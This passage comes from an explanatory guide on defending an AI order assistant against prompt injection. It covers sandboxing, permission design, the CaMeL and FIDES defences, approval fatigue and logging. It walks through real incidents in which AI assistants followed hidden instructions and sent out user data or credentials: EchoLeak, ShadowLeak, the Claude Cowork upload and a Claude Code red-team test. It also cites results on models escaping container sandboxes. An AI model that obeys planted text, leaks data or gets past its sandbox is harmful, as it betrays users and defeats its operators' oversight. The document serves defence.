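Start-up time affects security because developers may reuse a sandbox if starting a new one is slow. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a sandbox that persists across users becomes a channel between their sessions. A snapshot could make start-up fast enough for the shop to use a fresh sandbox for every question, provided that the shop takes the snapshot before loading any customer's orders.

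### The order assistant's program in four set-ups

Suppose an injection has succeeded completely and the attacker controls every line of the program. The shop could run it in one of four ways:

- **No sandbox.** The program runs on the shop's server with the application's permissions.
- **Container with an open network.** The program connects to the order database through the assistant's account, which can read every row. The shop keeps one container running for all customers.
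- **Container with no network.** The program can't connect to the database, so the shop copies the whole order table into the container as a read-only file. Again, one container serves everyone.
- **Fresh virtual machine.** The shop starts a new machine for each question, without a network, copies in only the signed-in customer's orders and destroys the machine afterwards.

Both containers and the virtual machine have limits on memory, processors, number of processes and running time.

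| Could the program... | No sandbox | Container, open network | Container, no network | Fresh virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the server's files? | Yes, any that the application can read | No, only those in the container | No, only those in the container | No, only those in the machine |
| Reach internal systems? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exhaust resources? | Yes, the whole server's | The container's share, and it could overload the database | The container's share | Only its own share |
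| Leave something for the next customer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read other customers' orders? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The container with an open network protects the server's files but little else. It also has to hold the database password, which the generated code could send to an outsider. A proxy, a program outside the container that forwards requests, could add the password to each query so that the generated code never has it, but that code could still read every order while it ran.

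Cutting off the network protects the shop's internal systems, but the program can still leak the orders without it. The shop has put the whole orders table in the container, so the program can print the names and addresses, and the application will show them to the attacker as the answer. This agrees with gVisor's warning that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program keeps access to whatever the operator has let the sandbox reach.

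A reused container also puts customers who ask harmless questions at risk, because a hostile program might leave behind a changed file or a process that is still running when the next customer's question arrives. A read-only disk and a cleared temporary folder would help, but starting a new container each time is easier to get right.

The virtual machine has the best answers in the table mainly because the shop didn't copy other customers' orders into it and the machine no longer exists when the next customer arrives. A fresh container with no network and the same small file would give the same answers until somebody found a flaw in the shared kernel. If the shop can make only one improvement to its container with no network, it should reduce the data before it replaces the container.

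Without network access, programs can't download packages they turn out to need. Sivaraman and colleagues looked at 6,833 sessions in which AI agents wrote and ran code step by step. In 30.8% of them, the agent called for new packages after the first step. The shop can install the usual data-analysis packages beforehand, and these will probably cover most questions because its customers ask only about orders.

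The resource limits also apply to each sandbox separately. A customer who submits a thousand questions could start a thousand virtual machines, so the shop still needs a limit per customer, as on the order page.

### What the strictest set-up leaves open

Running the program in a fresh virtual machine does nothing to stop the attack in which a seller writes a remark asking for the buyer's history. The program only prints the remark, which the sandbox allows, and the model then calls the email function to send the history to the seller.

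The email function runs outside the virtual machine, in the shop's application and with the shop's credentials. Moving it inside would mean giving the machine a network connection and access to the email account, which would be worse. Similarly, in one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the sandbox covers the commands that the model runs, but Anthropic notes that the tools for editing files and the connectors to outside services still run directly on the user's computer. Users who want to sandbox everything together have to run Claude Code itself inside a sandbox. The shop's remedy is to restrict what the email function accepts.

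The program's output can also contain a script, which leaves the sandbox as text, so the application still has to encode the output before displaying it. If a question needs only a number, the application could reject any other output, but an answer about which seller was late has to contain words.

A program can also misuse the data it is supposed to have. In a long conversation, a remark from an earlier answer might lead the model to write a program that leaves out one seller's late deliveries, giving the buyer a false answer about her own orders. No sandbox can detect this, because adding up the wrong rows uses the same files and system calls as adding up the right ones.

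Network access creates another problem if the shop turns out to need it. Suppose the shop allows connections only to the delivery company's website so that customers can track their parcels. If that site has a contact form, a hostile program could use it to send the buyer's orders to someone else. For the same reason, Wang and Zheng regard a list of approved addresses as necessary but not sufficient.

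Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outside researchers reported in Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work on a user's own computer. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's service, because the product can't work without that connection. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. A proxy checked the destination, found it on the approved list and let the files through.

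Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects any request without that machine's own key. The shop could avoid the issue with the delivery company by having its own code look up the parcels before the program starts and put the results in the virtual machine along with the orders.

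### How Anthropic and OpenAI sandbox their products

Anthropic's and OpenAI's engineers have published accounts of how they isolate the code their models write.

| Product | Where the code runs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files last for one session |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | User's computer, under process limits | Writes only in the project folder; no network by default |
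| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Access only to the folders it needs and those the user selects |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the cloud at launch in May 2025 | Container on OpenAI's servers | No internet access |
| Codex on Windows | User's computer, under a separate Windows account | Writes only in the project folder; no internet unless the user allows it |

The order assistant most resembles claude.ai. Its programs run on the operator's servers and don't need a customer's files, so the shop can isolate them strongly without inconveniencing anyone. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes a similar setup for the first version of Codex, in which each agent has its own container.

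Tools on a programmer's own computer are harder to isolate because they have to work with that person's files. Claude Code at first asked for permission before it changed anything or ran a command. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The sandbox lets Claude Code work freely within fixed limits and ask only when it needs to go outside them. This reduced requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts*. The reduction doesn't prove that the tool is safer, but it does mean people have fewer requests to approve carelessly.

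A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked program with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system's settings to remove the network limits.

Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine because most of its users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous. At first the whole assistant ran inside the machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left only code execution inside.

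OpenAI's engineers had to build much of the Windows sandbox for Codex themselves. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025 users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything. A throwaway virtual machine would have given stronger isolation, but Codex needs the user's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include such a machine. The first prototype blocked the network by changing settings that most programs use, but a program could ignore them, so Wiesen calls the block "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the system's firewall blocks that account's outside connections.

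OpenAI also restricts Codex's network access when its own staff use it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes separate lists of approved and blocked destinations. Any unfamiliar destination needs approval, which may come from a second model instead of a person if the request is low-risk.

In a February 2026 exercise, a member of Anthropic's security team sent an employee a friendly email containing a request to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the request included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Training the model to follow its user doesn't help when the user has unknowingly pasted in the attack, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped it.

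### Where these sandboxes have failed

In Anthropic's experience, the widely used components (gVisor, the system-call filters and the virtual machines) were dependable, and the failures were in the company's own additions. The proxy that Anthropic wrote for Cowork let files out. Three other reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, concerned Claude Code's start-up. The program read settings from a project folder, and could run commands from them, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The sandbox wasn't at fault, because it can't protect against code that runs before the sandbox starts.

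These are one company's reports about its own products and cover only a handful of flaws, but they fit the other evidence. NVIDIA's testers also escaped through restrictions specific to one application, and Wiesen's first network block was custom-built. A small development team would do better to use an existing container or virtual machine and spend its time checking what it has connected to that sandbox.

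Language models may also help attackers find mistakes in a sandbox's settings faster. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately added to containers, and Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the test's scale. This ability makes leftover permissions and late security updates more dangerous, though the result doesn't mean that models can escape a correctly configured sandbox.

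Strong isolation can also hide an attack from the people who should notice it. Companies considering Cowork asked why their security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine. The isolation that confined Claude also blocked their software. Anthropic lets administrators collect records afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring. The order assistant's virtual machines would disappear within seconds, along with any trace of what a program had done. The shop should therefore save each program and its result outside the machine, where an employee can compare them with the customer's question.

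## Limiting what the application may do with untrusted text

Even if the shop sandboxes the order assistant's programs, the seller's remark can still cause the assistant to misuse its email function. The shop therefore also has to restrict what the assistant may do, as OWASP advises. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files, shows how much such an attack can achieve without malicious code.

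### EchoLeak

Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents and puts them all into one prompt.
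3. The model follows the email's instructions and includes the address of an image in its answer. The address contains confidential details from the prompt.
4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically, and this request delivers the details to the outsider's server.

The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most a broken image. Two other safeguards should have prevented the leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the check missed one way of writing them. The page loaded images only from approved domains, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch outside addresses on request. Anthropic's proxy for Cowork failed for much the same reason.

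Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a product in real use, but that seems too strong. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists similar findings by researchers about ChatGPT and Google Bard in 2023 and Slack in 2024, among others.

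### The lethal trifecta

The trifecta in Willison's title consists of three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

Copilot had all three. It could read the company's files, it read emails from strangers, and its answers could make the employee's device contact an outside server.

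Removing any one of these three conditions would have stopped EchoLeak. Without access to private data, Copilot could have sent out only information the outsider was already free to read. Without the outsider's email, the model would not have received the malicious instructions, although it could still have leaked something by mistake. Without the automatic image request, the confidential details would have stayed on the screen of an employee who was allowed to see them. Most of the companies on Willison's list fixed their products by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

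Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out of the application, and so can a link that someone clicks. The seller's obvious option is the order assistant's email function. A customer who attacks directly doesn't need it, because the assistant displays its answer on her own screen. The shop can't prevent that without switching the assistant off, so it has to stop the assistant from accessing other people's orders.

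The three properties make theft possible but not certain, since the model still has to follow the attacker's text.

### Harm without theft

An attacker can do harm without extracting confidential data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant that an outsider could use to delete an urgent message, hide it in a folder the user rarely opens, or email a colleague asking for approval of a risky change.

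Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms by widening two of Willison's conditions. An assistant should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task requires an assistant to process untrusted text, access private data, and change data or send messages, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. Its developers could keep out untrusted text by letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders. They could remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict what it sends by having the user check any draft that isn't to a trusted recipient.

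An assistant can also switch between combinations. It might start by searching the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. Those connections must stay off, because text from the web is still in the prompt and could direct what the assistant does with the files.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta had covered only theft. But he soon added that combining A and C isn't safe either, since an assistant that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. The seriousness of this objection depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If the shop's order system counts, an assistant that can cancel orders already has property B. An assistant that only posts public product reviews probably doesn't have it, yet hostile text could still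 make it fill the site with spam.

Dropping C doesn't remove every harm either. An assistant that can only answer questions may still give a buyer false information that a seller planted. Meta acknowledges this and describes the rule as a supplement to giving software as few permissions as possible.

### Authority that falls with the text

David C cites a more general principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads strangers' emails should therefore have no tools that the business would refuse to give a stranger.

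When the order assistant answers a customer's question, it should have only that customer's permissions, so the shop should connect it to the database under her identity instead of through an account that can read every row. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same for a booking assistant, whose user might try to find out a friend's appointments or other diners' allergies. They expect the assistant to remain just as useful, because the user had no right to that information.

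Once a seller's remark enters the prompt, the text comes from two people. The natural reading of the principle is that the assistant keeps only the authority they share:

authority = (what the customer may do) ∩ (what the seller may do)

The assistant may still display an answer that contains the seller's remark, because the seller is allowed to show the buyer a remark. But it must not send the seller the buyer's order history, even though the buyer could, because the seller is not allowed to obtain it.

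If the shop's code fills in the customer's email address, the seller's remark can trigger an email only to that customer. The remark might still influence the wording, and a fraudulent request for payment looks more convincing when it comes from the shop's address. A fixed template with a space for the total would prevent the seller from influencing the wording.

Permissions that match the user's own can still be too broad for the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an assistant that pays invoices and detects that a subscription it needs is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the amount is below the limit, so every system involved would allow the payment. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the assistant to do. OpenAI recommends credentials that cover one task and soon expire.

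The principle is also inconvenient when applied strictly. Suppose the customer asks why a parcel is late and wants the order cancelled if the seller hasn't sent it. The assistant has to read the seller's remark to find out whether the parcel was sent, and after that it may no longer cancel anything. Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping untrusted text, such as the remark, away from the model that chooses the actions.

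### Six ways to keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this. All six aim to stop untrusted text from triggering any harmful action after a model has read it. The table applies the designs to the order assistant.

| Design | How the order assistant would work | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of the shop's fixed actions and never receives the result | Lead the model to pick the wrong action |
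| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any remark, and the application allows no others | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each remark and returns only "late" or "not late", and ordinary code counts the answers | Falsify the answer for one order |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another without tools reads the remarks | Falsify what the second model extracts |
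| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, including any email, before it reads any remark | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the customer's question before a model words the reply | Influence the lookup, but not the wording of the reply directly |

Context minimisation is a defence against direct injection. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The application then removes the customer's text from the context, so the model writes the quote from the query's result alone.

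A fixed plan gives less protection when its steps are powerful. Suppose an assistant that tidies a user's files has committed to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A malicious file could still cause it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public drive.

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, prevents the planning model from ever reading the untrusted text. Suppose the customer wants the assistant to write to a repair firm that a seller has mentioned in a remark:

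1. The planning model tells the reading model to find the firm's email address in the remark.
2. The reading model, which has no tools, returns an address. Ordinary software stores it as a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model produces an email call with that name in the address field.
4. The software replaces the name with the stored address and sends the email.

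No instruction in the remark reaches the planning model. But if the seller has put a false address in the remark, the email goes to that address.

The order assistant is already close to one of these designs. Its model writes the program from the customer's question before it sees any remark. But in the second prompt, the model reads the program's output and can still call the email function. The shop could require the model to decide at the start whether the customer wants an email, and give it no tools when it writes the answer. In a longer conversation, the shop would also have to keep earlier answers out of the prompt that produces the next program, because they may contain remarks.

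Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the designs by working through ten applications rather than by attacking finished systems. Their argument is convincing where a design makes an action impossible, for example when the model that reads the untrusted text has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose assistant this way with current models, and they recommend building assistants for specific jobs and combining several designs.

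### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a program fixed in advance with labels on data. It would handle the request about the repair firm as follows:

1. A model that receives only the user's request writes a program with all the necessary steps.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model without tools.
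3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy and stops the call if they don't match.

The labels can stop the false address that the dual LLM design lets through. The address is labeled as coming from the seller, and the shop's policy could forbid sending order data to an address from a seller. The same check would catch the seller's false notice that the buyer has changed her email address, because the new address also comes from the seller.

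*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, the simulated assistant that Liu used to compare filters. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant without defences, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded.

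On these figures, the shop's assistant would fail about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. In return, hostile text in the data can't add a step to the program, because the steps are fixed before the text arrives, as in a parameterised query. The data also can't go anywhere the policy forbids. Both protections hold however the attacker words the text, because the interpreter is ordinary software and doesn't follow instructions in data.

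The guarantee has several gaps. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent false text, so a hostile remark can still produce a misleading summary. It also treats the user's request as trusted, including any text the user pastes in from a stranger. In the order assistant, the customer may also be an attacker, and CaMeL doesn't stop her from steering the program through her own request. It would therefore have to run with her own database permissions.

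A program's actions can also leak information, even when the data it sends does not. If a program contacts a delivery company once for each late parcel, the company can count the requests and learn how many parcels were late, even though no request contains the customer's history. Security engineers call this a side channel. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system.

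### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, also uses labels but lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the assistant combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

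Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and the values it uses, come from trusted data.
- Data may be sent only if recipients ⊆ readers, meaning that everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

Suppose only the buyer and the shop may read her order history, while the buyer, the shop and the seller may read the remark. A message that combines the two may go only to the buyer and the shop. If the remark leads the assistant to address such a message to the seller, the second rule blocks the call. The first rule would also block it, because the remark is untrusted.

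In the simplest version of this scheme, one untrusted remark makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the assistant can do little afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's input by storing it in variables, as in the dual LLM design. If the plan depends on something in the data, a second model can answer a question about it in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit of information, and a choice from twelve options conveys log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. Neither answer can contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the assistant to act on it. A single bit can still matter, for instance if it decides whether a customer gets a £500 refund.

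Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against a basic assistant and 21 against FIDES. With rules, none succeeded against either. These counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including some in which the attack altered text without causing a forbidden action or leak. Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't prevent an attack from making an answer false.

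The rules also blocked legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each assistant completed without an attack. Its second column gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the data contains, such as "read this email and set up the meeting it asks for".

| Simulated setting | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Basic assistant, no rules | Basic assistant, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
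|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the basic assistant's completion rate fell from 84% to 42%, and FIDES reached 50%. In banking, many tasks consist of opening a file and doing what it says, which the rules forbid. Tasks that don't depend on such data make up about 56% of the total, so FIDES's 50% is close to a rough ceiling. In travel, few tasks are of this kind, and the main problem was that GPT-4o mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which is stronger at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

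Better models should therefore recover much of the loss in travel but little of it in banking. However, the test left out restricted answers, which might have allowed a few more tasks to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for such defences is tasks that must act on untrusted content. The shop will rarely face this problem if the order assistant's customers mostly want totals and delivery dates, but it will when a customer says "do whatever the seller needs for the return".

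### A test with an adapting attacker

The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from tests against fixed sets of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve other published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 500 participants in an online competition collectively defeated all twelve. Those defences relied on training, prompting or filtering, and didn't control the model's actions from outside it.

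Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that operates outside the assistant. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the assistant may use and what values it may pass to them. A language model writes these rules for each task and may extend them as the task proceeds. They targeted this model, the only part of Progent that can be manipulated with text, by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved.

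The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 24 AgentDojo tasks in three settings, and was repeated three times. Without a defence, 25.8% of standard attacks succeeded. With Progent, the success rate was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for the adaptive attack.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder wording was less effective on the assistant itself. In one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the other two. They also didn't try attacks that use only permitted actions, which are the obvious choice against a defence that checks permissions, and they didn't test CaMeL or FIDES.

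Outside controls should still hold up better than filters, because they can limit the damage even after an attacker has manipulated the model. This advantage applies only to controls that text can't influence, which excludes Progent's rule-writing model and a person who clicks "approve".

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide what each tool may do and which data to trust. The FIDES researchers covered all four settings with three general policies, but they also had to label what every tool returned. In the order assistant, the developers would mark order numbers as trusted and sellers' remarks and product names as untrusted. If they later add a field for gift messages and forget to label it, the protection can fail without warning. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer for the shop,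 although a forgotten label would then block legitimate requests.

Having a model write the rules saves human work, but it can require more model calls and leave more tasks unfinished. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, a small model needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent as without it, and its task completion under standard attacks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Completion of banking tasks didn't fall, but completion of office tasks fell by half. A stronger model would probably write better rules, so these figures are more an indication of what can go wrong than a prediction of what will happen.

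The shop's rules could be much simpler than those of a general assistant. Two rules cover most of what the shop needs: the application may read only the customer's rows, and it may write only to her address. Neither rule requires labeling any text.

### Users who approve by habit

When a rule would block something useful, the application can ask a person to approve it. Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two rely on this for some tasks. It works only if people read what they approve. Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure isn't an error rate, but a person who approves nearly everything is a poor defence against the rare request that should be refused.

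Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the effort of checking depends on the setting. A draft email is easy to check on a desktop screen but much harder to check when a smartwatch reads it aloud. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in characters the screen doesn't display.

OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. It also warns that if the assistant has already read something sensitive, approval before sending doesn't undo that, and the data may get out by another permitted route.

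The shop should therefore ask for confirmation rarely, and only about things the customer can judge. If she wants her order history sent to a new address, the application could display the address and the list of orders and wait for her to confirm. The shop's own code should write the confirmation message. If the model wrote it, a seller's remark could lead the model to include a reassuring explanation for an unfamiliar address.

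### What logging adds

Logs can reveal an attack that the other measures missed or only partly contained, although they don't stop it. The victim may see no sign of the attack. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so even a suspicious employee would have had trouble finding the cause.

OpenAI lists the minimum an operator should record:

- who started the task, and which assistant carried it out
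- the relevant context and policy
- each tool call and its destination
- approvals and refusals
- the result, including what changed

With these records, the shop could tell a blocked attempt from a completed leak. A refused call is also better evidence of an attack than a filter's alarm, because an honest question about spending is unlikely to lead the model to request a stranger's orders. Models do sometimes make unnecessary calls, so the shop should look for repeated refusals. If the log includes the remarks in the prompt at the time, an employee can trace a refused call to a particular seller and search for the same text on other orders.

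The operator has to log the application's actions on the system that performs them. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool find sensitive messages and send them to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the customer's own browser and security software might have recorded nothing, because the request came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there is no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack.

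Detailed logs create their own privacy risk. A complete record of the order assistant's prompts would duplicate customers' orders and questions, giving attackers another attractive target. OpenAI suggests keeping the decisions and references needed to reconstruct an event while removing or protecting private content. David C wants operators to consider logging the model's full input and output, which makes an injection much easier to find. The shop could combine these approaches by keeping full prompts for a few weeks under strict access controls and only the tool calls after that.

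A log helps during an attack only if someone can act on it. OpenAI notes that stopping an assistant and withdrawing its access are separate steps. If the shop ends a hijacked conversation, a database credential from that conversation may remain valid. If the shop cancels only the credential, an email already in the queue will still go out.
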